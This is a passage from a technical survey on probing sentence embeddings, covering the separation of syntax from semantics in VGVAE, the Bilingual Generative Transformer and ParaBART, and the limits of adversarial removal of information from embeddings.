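| Task | Items removed | BERT, full test | Random, full test | BERT, after removal | Random, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
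| Named entities (CoNLL 2003) | 86.9 | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Phrase type (OntoNotes) | 45.0 | 79.1 | 60.4 | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Whether two words are linked (English Web Treebank) | 42.4 | 83.7 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 72.7 |

The gap between the pretrained and random encoders grew from 14 points to 36 on parts of speech and more than doubled on named entities. It grew by only 3 points on phrase types and shrank slightly on links between words, so memorised test items do not explain every strong score by a random encoder. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoder's score fell by a larger proportion than the pretrained encoder's.

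Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that an ordinary probe can distinguish trained from untrained encoders once the test set is clean, and they doubt that measuring description length is necessary for large datasets. They point out that for a simple probe, the standard formula for the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself depends on the number of parameters and examples, not on the embeddings. But that formula is an approximation for large datasets. It doesn't capture how quickly a probe learns from small ones, and faster learning shortens the online code. Their random encoder also had random word vectors, whereas Voita and Titov's kept ELMo's trained ones, so part of the wider gap they found reflects knowledge of individual words.

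The phrase-type task is the closest to sentence probing, because its input is the average of a phrase's token vectors. Whole sentences seldom appear in both the training and test data, but the cues that predict their labels do. A comparable filter for sentence probing would remove every test sentence that Naive Bayes classifies correctly. That would be about 53% of the sentences for top constituents when Naive Bayes uses word pairs, about 24% for tree depth, and nearly all for word content.

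## Two models that split a sentence into two vectors

A single sentence embedding mixes words, grammar and meaning, and probing can only measure how easily each can be read from it. Some researchers have instead trained models to produce two vectors for each sentence, one for its meaning and one for its form. Probing can then test whether the split worked, because the two vectors should do well on different tasks. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also kept a syntactic and a semantic vector, but they probed only the two concatenated, so their scores don't show how well the vectors specialised.

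Two models from 2019 have separate scores for each of their two vectors. One model was trained on paraphrases and the other on translations, and their designers disagreed about which vector should hold the syntax.

### Rebuilding a sentence from two vectors

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019) built the vMF-Gaussian variational autoencoder (VGVAE) in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution instead of a single point, and the decoder rebuilds the sentence using a random draw from it. Training also adds a penalty when the distribution differs from a fixed default, called the prior.

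For a sentence *x* with a semantic vector *y* and a syntactic vector *z*, training maximises the right-hand side of

log *p*(*x*) ≥ E[log *p*(*x* | *y*, *z*)] − KL(*q*(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y*)) − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the sentence from the two vectors. Each KL term is the penalty for one vector, where *q* is the distribution that the encoder outputs and *p*(*y*) or *p*(*z*) is the prior. For one dimension of *z* with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is half the square of the mean, so it is 0 for a mean of 0 and 2 for a mean of 2. If the encoder outputs the prior for every sentence, the penalty is zero, but the vector carries no information about the sentence.

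Both vectors have 50 dimensions. The syntactic vector has an ordinary Gaussian prior. The semantic vector uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution (the "vMF" in the name), which is a distribution over directions and so suits comparison by cosine similarity. After training, the mean serves as the embedding.

The formula does not force the model to put meaning in *y* and syntax in *z*. In the basic version, both encoders average word vectors and pass the result through a small network, and the decoder predicts the sentence's words without their order. The two vectors ended up similar. On the STS Benchmark, the correlation with human ratings (times 100) was 45.5 for the semantic vector and 40.8 for the syntactic one.

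### Three losses that push the vectors apart

Chen and colleagues therefore added three training losses. They trained the model on half a million pairs from ParaNMT, a collection of English paraphrases produced by machine translation.

The paraphrase reconstruction loss assumes that two paraphrases, such as "You will save her" and "You're gonna save her life", have the same meaning and differ only in syntax.

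1. The model computes a semantic and a syntactic vector for each sentence.
2. It swaps the two semantic vectors.
3. The decoder rebuilds each sentence from its own syntactic vector and the other sentence's semantic vector.

This works only if the semantic vectors are interchangeable. The first sentence's syntactic vector has to supply everything that distinguishes that sentence from the second, including the grammar and the choice of words, such as whether to mention her life.

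The discriminative paraphrase loss uses only the semantic vectors. For a sentence *x*₁, its paraphrase *x*₂ and an unrelated sentence *n*₁, it computes

max(0, δ − *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) + *d*(*x*₁, *n*₁)),

where *d* is cosine similarity and δ is a margin. It adds the same term for *x*₂ with an unrelated sentence of its own. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and the paraphrases have a similarity of 0.8. An unrelated sentence with a similarity of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.2, while one with 0.3 gives no loss. To make the task hard, Chen and colleagues chose as *n*₁ the most similar sentence, other than the paraphrase, from a pool of 20 training batches. They introduced this loss only in the second pass through the data, because early in training the model picked poor examples.

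The word position loss uses only the syntactic vector. A small network takes that vector and the vector of one word from the sentence, and predicts the word's position. Earlier research had found that word order helps little in predicting similarity in meaning, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that position belongs with syntax. An encoder that only averages word vectors loses their order, so it must learn which order is likely for a given set of words.

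Korbak (2020), in *Where Syntax Ends and Semantics Begin*, reviews VGVAE and a similar model, and calls it naive to treat syntax as word order and meaning as a bag of words. English uses word order to show who is the subject and who is the object, but Polish marks these roles with case endings and has a much looser word order, so a loss based on position may capture something different in Polish.

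The problem also arises in English. Chen and colleagues later replaced the syntactic encoder with a recurrent network, but the semantic encoder averages word vectors in every version. The semantic vector therefore stays the same when the subject and object change places. Only the syntactic vector can encode who did what to whom, although that is part of the sentence's meaning.

### Borrowing the parse of the nearest neighbour

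Chen and colleagues did not use the SentEval probing tasks. To test for meaning, they measured how well the cosine similarity between two sentences' vectors matched human ratings on the STS datasets, scoring the semantic and syntactic vectors separately. They wanted the syntactic vector to score low, but random numbers would also score low, so they needed a second test to find out whether that vector held any syntax.

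The second test predicts a sentence's constituency tree by copying the tree of another sentence.

1. An automatic parser supplies trees for five million sentences from ParaNMT.
2. The researchers set aside 300 test sentences of each length and remove their paraphrases from the rest.
3. For each test sentence, they find the remaining sentence of the same length whose vector is closest by cosine similarity.
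4. They take that neighbour's tree as the prediction and compare it with the test sentence's own tree, using the F1 score.

Choosing a neighbour at random gives an F1 of 19.2. Always choosing the best available neighbour gives the upper bound of 71.1, which is below 100 because few sentences have an exact structural match in the collection. Requiring equal length prevents a vector from scoring well by encoding length alone.

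The table shows the scores for both vectors as Chen and colleagues added the losses.

| Version | STS Benchmark, semantic | STS Benchmark, syntactic | Parse F1, semantic | Parse F1, syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 45.5 | 40.8 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| With word position loss | 51.5 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 28.2 |
| With paraphrase reconstruction loss | 67.9 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 26.9 |
| With discriminative paraphrase loss | 68.4 | 37.8 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
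| All three losses | 72.3 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| All three, recurrent syntactic encoder | 72.5 | 16.3 | 25.7 | 37.3 |
| All three, recurrent syntactic encoder and decoder | 72.9 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 |

In the full model, the semantic vector scores 72.9 on the STS Benchmark and the syntactic vector 11.3. On parsing, the syntactic vector scores higher, at 38.8 against 25.3. Each training loss raised the semantic vector's STS score and lowered the syntactic vector's, even the word position loss, which uses no paraphrases.

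The parsing scores show a less complete separation. When Chen and colleagues added the losses, the syntactic vector's F1 rose from 25.0 to 38.8, while the semantic vector's barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.3. The semantic vector had little syntax to lose, since an average of word vectors trained on the same paraphrases scores 25.5.

Most of the syntactic vector's improvement came from changing the encoder architecture. With all three losses and averaging encoders, the two vectors scored 25.4 and 29.3, only about 4 points apart. Switching to a recurrent encoder raised the syntactic vector's score by 8 points, presumably because this encoder reads the words in order. The final gap therefore partly reflects the fact that only the syntactic encoder has access to word order.

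The gain in semantic similarity from splitting the sentence was also small. The word-average baseline, which Chen and colleagues trained with only the discriminative paraphrase loss, scored 71.9 on the STS Benchmark, one point below the full model's semantic vector. Training on paraphrases therefore accounts for most of the score.

#### A comparison by tree edit distance

The F1 test compares trees from the same automatic parser, so the parser's errors affect both the predictions and the answers. A second version uses hand-corrected trees from the Penn Treebank. Here the neighbour can have a different length, so Chen and colleagues scored the prediction by tree edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other (lower is better).

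Choosing a neighbour at random gives a distance of 121.4, and choosing the best available one gives about 51.6. The full model's syntactic vector reached 100.5. Skip-Thought, an undivided embedding, did slightly better at 99.5, and the average of BERT's token vectors reached 101.7. On F1, Skip-Thought scored only 30.9, well below the syntactic vector. The two measures may rank the models differently because of sentence length. Turning one tree into another of a very different size always takes many changes, so an embedding that encodes length well has an advantage when neighbours can be of any length.

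The semantic vector's distance rose from 109.3 to 114.6 as Chen and colleagues added the losses and recurrent networks, so by this measure it did lose some information. That could have been information about syntax or sentence length.

Both parsing tests use cosine similarity rather than a trained classifier, so they show what dominates each vector. The semantic vector's F1 is 25.3, but a linear probe might recover much more syntax from it. Chen and colleagues don't claim that meaning and syntax can be separated entirely.

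### Does the syntactic vector hold syntax or wording?

The nearest neighbours that Chen and colleagues print illustrate what each vector captures. For "you're gonna save her life", the closest sentence by semantic vector is "you will save her", and the closest by syntactic vector is "you're gonna give a speech". For the single word "starting", the neighbours by semantic vector include "begin" and "start", while those by syntactic vector include "getting", "heading" and "sitting".

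But the two sentences about saving and giving also share their first words. If the vectors stored common openings such as "you're gonna" but not the tree, these sentences would still be neighbours, and copying a neighbour's parse would often give a good result.

A follow-up doctoral thesis, Chen's (2022) *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation*, supports that suspicion. It describes an extended VGVAE that writes new sentences by combining the meaning of one sentence with the syntax of another. In one example, the meaning comes from "his teammates' eyes got an ugly, hostile expression" and the syntax from "the smell of flowers was thick and sweet". The desired result is "the eyes of his teammates had turned ugly and hostile".

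The syntactic encoder often captured particular words instead of structure, and the output kept exact pronouns and function words from the syntactic example. During training, word noising addresses this by randomly replacing words in the syntactic encoder's input with others of the same part of speech, so "Something funny happened" can become "eyebrow snotty locked". The pattern of word classes stays the same, but the encoder can no longer rely on the particular words.

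The average tree edit distance between the output and the desired sentence then fell from 10.6 to 6.8, and BLEU, which measures word overlap, rose from 3.5 to 13.0. Copying the syntactic example gives a distance of 5.9 and a BLEU score of 3.3, so the model had gained on both meaning and form. The large effect suggests that the earlier syntactic vector contained a lot of information about vocabulary, but it doesn't show how much this contributed to the 2019 parsing scores.

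#### Choosing between a paraphrase and a syntactic twin

Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2022) independently tested the extended model in *Exploiting Inductive Bias in Transformers for Unsupervised Disentanglement of Syntax and Semantics*, using the 800 test examples from the follow-up. Each example has a target sentence, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated sentence with similar syntax. They counted how often the target was closer to the paraphrase than to the unrelated sentence.

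With VGVAE's semantic vector, the paraphrase was closer 99.9% of the time. With its syntactic vector, the paraphrase was closer only 14.8% of the time, so the twin was closer in about 85% of cases. With Optimus, a large autoencoder that uses a single vector per sentence, the paraphrase was closer 91.8% of the time. An embedding can therefore strongly favour meaning on this test without separating it from syntax, which makes the syntactic vector's result more informative than the semantic vector's.

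The test has two limits. First, it shows which kind of similarity is stronger in a vector when meaning and syntax point to different sentences, but the weaker kind may still be present. Second, Chen selected the syntactic twins automatically by comparing part-of-speech sequences before editing them by hand, and word noising trains the syntactic encoder on the same kind of information. Felhi and colleagues note that part-of-speech sequences may not be a good measure of syntactic similarity.

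They also checked which source each generated sentence resembled. One measure compares the top two levels of the constituency trees, which is close to the top-constituents task. VGVAE's output matched the syntactic source 86.4% of the time. It matched the semantic source 39.9% of the time, about as often as unrelated sentences in the test set match (40.3%), so the semantic vector had no visible influence on the main structure of the output.

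However, the syntactic vector also influenced the meaning. When the semantic source was "we have destroyed the 49th armored division" and the syntactic source was "concomitant usage is not recommended", the model generated "armored division hasn't destroyed", with a negation from the syntactic source, which should have supplied only the form.

Measuring meaning in such output is difficult because VGVAE often replaces a word with a related one, such as "lunch boxes" with "snacks", which does little to raise a score based on word overlap. On Meteor, which is based mainly on shared words, VGVAE's output was about equally similar to the semantic source (17.6) and the syntactic source (15.3). Felhi and colleagues found a clear difference, 0.58 against 0.18, when they compared embeddings from ParaBART, a model trained to remove syntax from a semantic embedding.

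### Learning from translations

*A Bilingual Generative Transformer for Semantic Sentence Embedding* (Wieting, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2019) used translations instead of paraphrases. A translation keeps a sentence's meaning but replaces most of its words and adapts its grammar. Whatever an English sentence and its French translation share is therefore likely to be part of the meaning, while their differences are more likely to be matters of style or language.

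The Bilingual Generative Transformer has three vectors for each translation pair: a shared semantic vector *s*, an English language vector *e* and a French language vector *f*. One decoder rebuilds the English sentence from *s* and *e*, and another rebuilds the French sentence from *s* and *f*. The training objective has the same form as VGVAE's:

E[log *p*(English | *s*, *e*) + log *p*(French | *s*, *f*)] − KL(*s*) − KL(*e*) − KL(*f*),

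where each KL term is again the cost of moving that vector's distribution away from the prior.

The KL penalties encourage the separation. Suppose both decoders need the information that the sentence is about a dog, and storing it once adds 5 units to the total penalty. Storing it in the shared vector then adds 5, while storing it separately in each language vector adds 10. A detail that only the French decoder needs, such as the gender of an article, adds 5 in either place, so putting it in the shared vector doesn't reduce the penalty.

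The semantic encoder reads only one sentence of each pair, alternating between the two languages during training. When it reads the English sentence, it must produce a vector that also helps to rebuild the French one. Because the encoder needs only one sentence, the trained model can embed sentences that have no translation. Wieting and colleagues added an ordinary translation objective during training because it improved the results.

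The shared vector isn't restricted to meaning. If an English sentence and its French translation both begin with a subordinate clause, it is more efficient for the model to store that fact once, in the shared vector. Wieting and colleagues expect this vector to contain any semantic, syntactic and stylistic information that the two sentences share. VGVAE, by contrast, is designed to keep as much syntax as possible out of its semantic vector.

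#### How much the separation helps

Wieting and colleagues trained the model on a million English–French pairs and tested the semantic vector on the STS datasets from 2012 to 2016. They compared it with versions of the model that lacked one component. One test set contains only pairs where word overlap is a misleading guide to similarity in meaning. For example, "Other ways are needed" and "It is necessary to find other means" share only the word "other", but people rated their similarity 4.5 out of 5. The table gives the correlation with human ratings, times 100.

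| Model | STS 2012–2016 | Misleading pairs | English–Spanish pairs | English–Arabic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation objective only | 71.4 | 34.1 | 64.1 | 37.6 |
| Without the prior | 71.6 | 31.7 | 68.0 | 66.5 |
| Without language vectors | 72.3 | 35.5 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| Full model | 73.1 | 34.6 | 75.6 | 73.5 |

The language vectors add 0.8 points on the ordinary English pairs and nothing on the misleading ones. They add 3 points on English–Spanish pairs and 4 points when both sentences are in Spanish (85.7 against 81.7), but almost nothing on English–Arabic pairs. The prior helps more when the two sentences are in different languages, and Wieting and colleagues attribute most of that gain to its regularising effect, which keeps the vectors from becoming needlessly complex. The full model does very well on similarity, but a semantic vector can be good without a separate vector for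 the remaining information.

*Beyond Contrastive Learning* (Wieting, Clark and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 92 languages. Separate networks for each language would have been impractical, so the model used one semantic encoder, one language encoder and one decoder for all of them. On an overall score combining similarity, finding translations and retrieving questions, a 24-layer model reached 58.1, compared with 55.9 for the translation objective alone. Removing the KL penalty lowered the score to 55.7, while using one encoder for both vectors lowered it only to 57.0. The penalty for storing information twice therefore mattered more than having a separate encoder for each vector. These tests measure how useful the shared vector is, but don't show which information it left out.

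#### What each vector contains

Wieting and colleagues first tested the language vector on similarity. Its average correlation on the five STS years was 52.8, compared with 73.1 for the semantic vector and 48.1 for a transformer with random weights. They conclude that the language vector captures little meaning. It does capture some, since it scored 12 points higher than the random transformer on the 2016 data.

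They then trained probes on English sentences, using the SentEval tasks and new punctuation tasks. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for the English–French model and for a translation model with one vector per sentence.

| Task | Semantic vector | English language vector | Translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 29.7 | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| Top constituents | 70.5 | 63.6 | 65.9 |
| Word content | 77.4 | 65.4 | 80.2 |
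| Subject number | 84.6 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| Object number | 80.9 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Sentence length | 73.0 | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Number of punctuation marks | 60.7 | 65.3 | 56.9 |
| First punctuation mark | 87.9 | 92.2 | 88.3 |

Probes recovered words, grammatical number and syntax more easily from the semantic vector, and length and punctuation more easily from the language vector. Wieting and colleagues count this as a success, including the concentration of syntax in the semantic vector. VGVAE and ParaBART aim to remove syntax from the semantic vector, so by their standard its 70.5% accuracy on the top-constituent task would be a failure.

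The separation is only partial. Given the language vector alone, a probe can identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains almost two times out of three. This is likely because a translation doesn't always determine the exact English word. The French sentence may not determine whether the English one has "begin" or "start", for example, so the English language vector has to encode which word was used.

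The evidence on tree depth is especially weak. The two vectors differ by 1.7 points, and both score below the 2018 bag of vectors (37.1%). The top-constituent task shows a clearer difference, but the semantic vector's 70.5% is only slightly above the 2018 bag of vectors (68.1%). Wieting and colleagues report no probing scores for an untrained transformer, so some of the accuracy in both columns may come from the architecture and word cues.

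The semantic vector also beats the translation model on top constituents, by 4.6 points. The translation model lacks both the language vectors and the prior, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference. The language vectors may have helped by holding other information so that the semantic vector didn't have to.

### When the other language is Japanese

Wieting and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other languages. All the tasks in the table below use English sentences, so any change in the scores reflects the language paired with English. Each cell gives the accuracy for the semantic vector, then for the English language vector.

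| Other language | Tree depth | Top constituents | Word content | Subject number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 29.7 / 28.0 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 77.4 / 65.4 | 84.6 / 75.2 |
| Spanish | 32.5 / 29.1 | 71.0 / 63.9 | 77.3 / 63.3 | 85.7 / 75.7 |
| Arabic | 32.1 / 28.4 | 71.7 / 60.7 | 71.9 / 71.2 | 81.9 / 76.2 |
| Turkish | 30.6 / 28.3 | 66.0 / 63.1 | 75.2 / 67.1 | 81.7 / 77.3 |
| Japanese | 27.5 / 28.0 | 58.9 / 64.6 | 70.1 / 70.0 | 68.0 / 77.6 |

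The pattern reverses with Japanese. The language vector does better by almost 6 points on top constituents and almost 10 on subject number. Its half-point lead on tree depth could be chance, and the two vectors are level on word content. Wieting and colleagues point out that Japanese has a very different writing system from English and puts the verb after the object.

The language vector's scores barely change from one language to another, staying between 60.7% and 64.6% on top constituents. The reversal happens because the semantic vector's score falls by more than 11 points from French to Japanese. This fits the reasoning that a feature of English grammar is worth storing in the shared vector only if it also helps to rebuild the other sentence. Japanese nouns usually have no separate plural form, so knowing whether an English subject is singular or plural often doesn't help the Japanese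 decoder.

The translation model shows the same decline without any language vectors. Its top-constituents score was 65.9% with French and 54.1% with Japanese. But in 2018, replacing French with Finnish as the target language made almost no difference to that score.

Word content follows a different pattern. The semantic vector leads by 12 points with French, 14 with Spanish and 8 with Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet, but by less than one point with Arabic and Japanese. Wieting and colleagues explain that information about words takes less capacity to store in the shared vector when the two languages have letters in common. A name such as "Helen" can be spelled the same way in English and French. Since the meaning of words doesn't depend on the alphabet, part of the semantic vector's word-content score reflects spelling.

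The top constituents are much harder to read from the semantic vector with Japanese than with French, but the vector matches human judgements of similarity between English sentences almost as well, with an average STS correlation of 71.9 against 72.4.

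## ParaBART: removing syntax from a semantic embedding

VGVAE and the Bilingual Generative Transformer each learn a second vector for whatever the semantic vector leaves out. In *Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models*, Huang, Huang and Chang (2021) instead give ParaBART the syntax from an automatic parser, so the model only has to learn an embedding of the meaning. Ideally, they write, this embedding should not encode the sentence's syntax at all.

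Huang and colleagues start from BART, a transformer with an encoder and a decoder that learned to restore corrupted text. Averages of BART's token vectors do well on syntactic probes but match human ratings of similarity poorly. They think the match is poor because the vectors mix syntax with meaning.

### Writing a paraphrase to a given structure

ParaBART learns from a million paraphrase pairs from ParaNMT, the collection that also trained VGVAE. For each pair, training works as follows.

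1. The semantic encoder, a copy of BART's encoder, reads the first sentence. The average of its token vectors is the semantic embedding.
2. The syntactic encoder, a separate transformer, reads the parse of the second sentence without its words. For "This book is good." the input would be "(S (NP (DT) (NN)) (VP (VBZ) (ADJP)) (.))".
3. The decoder, a single layer from BART, receives the embedding and the syntactic encoder's vectors and learns to write the second sentence.

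The paraphrase loss adds up −log *p* over the words of the second sentence, where *p* is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct word:

*L*_para = −Σ log *p*(word *i* of the paraphrase | first sentence, parse of the paraphrase).

The parse gives the decoder the full structure of the output but none of its words. The decoder therefore has to get the content from the embedding, but it doesn't need the structure of the first sentence.

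The paraphrase loss does not penalise an embedding for keeping this structure. Encoders often keep information that their training task doesn't need, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense and number.

Many ParaNMT pairs also share most of their words, so the model could do well by copying. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues randomly hide about a fifth of the first sentence's tokens.

### The adversary

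Huang and colleagues add a direct penalty for syntax left in the semantic embedding *u*. They train a linear classifier, called an adversary, alongside the main model, and the main model's loss goes up when the classifier does well. The classifier receives *u* and predicts each label's share of all the labels in the first sentence's own parse. For example, the parse of "Dikoya is a village in Sri Lanka." has seven phrases if S counts as one: four noun phrases and one each of S, VP and PP. The correct answer is therefore 4/7 for NP and 1/7 for each of the others.

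If *h*(*t*) is the true share of label *t* and *y*(*t*) is the predicted share, the adversary's loss is

*L*_adv = −Σ *h*(*t*) log *y*(*t*), with *y* = softmax(*Wu* + *b*).

The softmax turns the linear scores into shares that add up to 1. The full objective is

min over the encoders and decoder, max over the adversary, of *L*_para − λ*L*_adv.

The adversary can change only the second term, and it increases the expression by making better predictions. The encoders and the decoder reduce the expression by generating better paraphrases and making the adversary's predictions worse. Each training step updates the adversary first, then the rest of the model.

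The weight λ on the adversary's loss is 0.1, so a change to the encoder that raises that loss by 1 lowers the encoder's total loss only if it raises the paraphrase loss by less than 0.1. Huang and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and chose the weight with the lowest paraphrase loss on validation pairs. This criterion doesn't measure how much syntax is removed, and a larger weight might have removed more.

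The adversary's target also leaves out a lot of syntax. "She left in the morning." and "In the morning she left." each contain one S, two noun phrases, one verb phrase and one prepositional phrase, so they have the same target. But their top constituents differ ("NP VP ." and "PP NP VP ."), and so do their depths (6 and 5). An embedding could keep these differences without making the adversary's task easier.

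### What the probes recovered

Huang and colleagues then froze the embeddings and trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on the three syntactic tasks from SentEval. They also tested the model without the adversary, and without both the adversary and the parse input, which makes it an ordinary paraphrasing model. The table gives probe accuracy in percent. The last column is the average correlation with human similarity ratings, times 100, over the STS datasets from 2012 to 2016 and the STS Benchmark.

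| Embedding | Bigram shift | Tree depth | Top constituents | STS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BART vectors | 90.5 | 47.8 | 80.1 | 54.2 |
| Paraphrasing only | 83.3 | 46.5 | 83.1 | 73.2 |
| With parse input, no adversary | 75.4 | 36.6 | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| Full ParaBART | 72.4 | 33.9 | 67.2 | 75.9 |

The full model scores 18 points lower than plain BART on bigram shift, 14 lower on tree depth and 13 lower on top constituents. Most of the drop comes from the parse input. Adding it to the paraphrasing model lowers the three scores by 8, 10 and 11 points, and adding the adversary lowers them by another 3 to 4.5.

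Training on paraphrases alone had little effect on tree depth and raised the top-constituents score by 3 points. This is probably because paraphrases often keep the main structure of the original, so a model that has to predict the structure of its output benefits from storing the structure of its input.

### Where the gain in similarity comes from

ParaBART averages 75.9 on STS, well above Sentence-BERT (70.6) and VGVAE (68.0) in the same comparison. Paraphrasing alone accounts for 19 points of its 21.7-point gain over plain BART, while the parse input adds 2.3 and the adversary 0.4. On the STS Benchmark alone, ParaBART scores slightly higher without the adversary (78.7 against 78.5).

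These figures are evidence against the idea that syntax makes plain BART bad at similarity. The paraphrasing model had about as much readable syntax as BART and still did far better at similarity. The cause may instead be that BART's embeddings nearly all point in a similar direction, as Tsukagoshi and colleagues found for BERT before fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues also built a test in which syntax should matter more, using question pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora. The easy set has 1,000 paraphrase pairs whose two questions have the same top constituents, and the hard set has 1,000 whose top constituents differ. Both sets also include the same 1,000 pairs that are not paraphrases, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers classify a pair as a paraphrase if the cosine similarity of its embeddings is above a threshold.

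| Embedding | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BART vectors | 72.3 | 64.1 | 8.2 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 80.7 | 72.4 | 8.3 |
| Sentence-BERT | 74.3 | 70.7 | 3.6 |
| Paraphrasing only | 76.1 | 69.9 | 6.2 |
| With parse input, no adversary | 76.8 | 72.1 | 4.7 |
| Full ParaBART | 76.5 | 72.7 | 3.8 |

The performance gap between easy and hard pairs shrinks as the model encodes less syntax, which Huang and colleagues predicted. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose embedding model, performs best on easy pairs but slightly worse than ParaBART on hard ones.

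The evidence is thin, though. ParaBART's lead on the hard pairs is 0.3 points, or six pairs out of 2,000. Sentence-BERT's accuracy drops even less than ParaBART's between the two sets, although it was not trained to ignore syntax. Huang and colleagues also chose each model's threshold on each set to maximize accuracy on that same set, which makes every score somewhat too high.

The two sets probably differ in vocabulary as well. The questions in one easy pair are identical except that one asks about the essential skills of "the project management" and the other about those of "a project manager". In one hard pair, "Is there a reason why we should travel alone?" and "What are some reasons to travel alone?" share only the words "travel" and "alone". The hard pair would also be harder for an embedding that mostly compares words.

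### How much syntax is left

ParaBART's embeddings contain less readable syntax than BART's, but they still contain a good deal. A small probe scores 33.9% on tree depth and 67.2% on top constituents, the main parts of a sentence, while always guessing the most common answer would score 17.9% and 5.0%.

These scores are close to those of the 2018 bag of vectors, which reached 37.1% and 68.1% with an MLP probe and 32.3% and 63.1% with logistic regression. The comparison is rough, because Conneau and colleagues tuned the size of their probe for each task and Huang and colleagues did not. Still, it suggests that ParaBART might have lost all of BART's syntax except what can be inferred from the words alone.

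The bigram shift results contradict that reading. The bag of vectors scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing, while ParaBART scored 72.4%, so its embedding must contain some information about word order, or at least about whether the order is normal. An embedding of meaning needs some information about word order to record who did what to whom.

Other models also score low on syntax tasks, even though they were not designed to remove syntax. The recent SBERT model in Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's tests scored below ParaBART on both tree depth and top constituents, though with a different probe. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a particular removal method works. Comparing ParaBART with its reduced versions gives much better evidence, because they share its data and architecture.

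#### The missing word-content score

Huang and colleagues report results on all three of SentEval's syntactic probing tasks but none of the other seven, so we can't tell from their results whether ParaBART's embeddings lost syntax selectively or became harder to probe in general. Word content is the most important of the missing tasks, because words are themselves cues to structure.

The probe's 67.2% on top constituents could come from words such as "did" and "because", in which case the embedding has kept its words and lost most of its structure, as intended. The embedding could instead have lost many of its words and kept some structure. A word-content score near BART's would favour the first explanation, and a much lower one would favour the second.

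During training, the decoder can get a sentence's content only from the semantic embedding, which gives some reason to expect the embedding to keep that content. The STS scores show that it keeps much of the meaning. But a paraphrasing model can store the meaning that "begin" and "start" share without storing which word occurred, so its word-content score could be low even if it lost little of the meaning.

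### Why an adversary at chance does not prove removal

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether a property is gone from a vector when an adversary can't predict it any better than by guessing. They trained a recurrent network to classify tweets, for example by whether the author had used a positive or a negative emoji. Alongside it, they trained an adversary with one hidden layer to predict the author's race (with dialect as a stand-in), gender or age from the network's vector.

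The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent.

| Main task | Attribute | Network trained without an adversary | Network trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
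| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training always removed some of the information, but never all of it. In the first row, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, seven points below the attacker's. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was higher, at 59.7%.

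Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss and several adversaries at once all helped in some settings, but none stopped the leak. The best result for race and sentiment was 54.8%, with five adversaries. With ten, the network no longer learned its main task.

One explanation is that the adversary trains on vectors that keep changing. Suppose the network marks an attribute with a positive number in one dimension. Once the adversary has learned this, training can push the network to use a negative number instead, and the adversary's predictions are wrong until it adjusts. The information stays in the vectors throughout, so a classifier trained on the final, fixed vectors will find it. Elazar and Goldberg did not test this explanation, but they did rule out that the network had removed the attributes only from its training tweets, because attackers recovered the attributes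 from those tweets too.

They advise checking every adversary with a separate classifier, preferably on new data. ParaBART's probes are such a check, and they succeed. Huang and colleagues don't report how well their adversary predicted the label shares, so it isn't known whether it ever reached chance.

#### Why training can prefer an encoder that keeps the property

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves, for a simplified linear model, that an encoder can still depend on the unwanted property and leave the adversary with exactly the same accuracy as a clean encoder would. This encoder also separates the main-task classes by a wider margin, so training will prefer it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the property is correlated with the main task on the hardest examples.

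In the same paper, RoBERTa was trained to detect contradictions, with an adversary for the presence of negation words. Adversarial training made the model rely only slightly less on negation. The adversary's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that the contradiction label alone would allow, since contradictions and negation tend to occur together. Accuracy at that level doesn't show whether the negation features are gone. The top-constituents score has the same problem, because an embedding that keeps all of its words but no structure should score about as high as the bag of vectors.

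#### Guarantees against every linear classifier

ParaBART's adversary is only one classifier. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the removal method that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later used for amnesic probing, proves that every linear classifier is limited to the loss of a constant guess or worse if and only if all classes have the same average vector. For top constituents, all 20 classes, including "NP VP ." and "WHNP SQ .", would need the same average embedding. ParaBART's objective does not enforce this.

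Even that guarantee wouldn't apply to a probe with a hidden layer. Suppose half the sentences of one class have the value 2 in some dimension and the other half have −2, while every sentence of another class has 0. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression can't use this dimension to separate them, but a probe that can use the absolute value separates them perfectly. ParaBART's adversary is linear, while the probes that tested it have a hidden layer, so they could succeed even if the adversary had completely failed to predict syntax.

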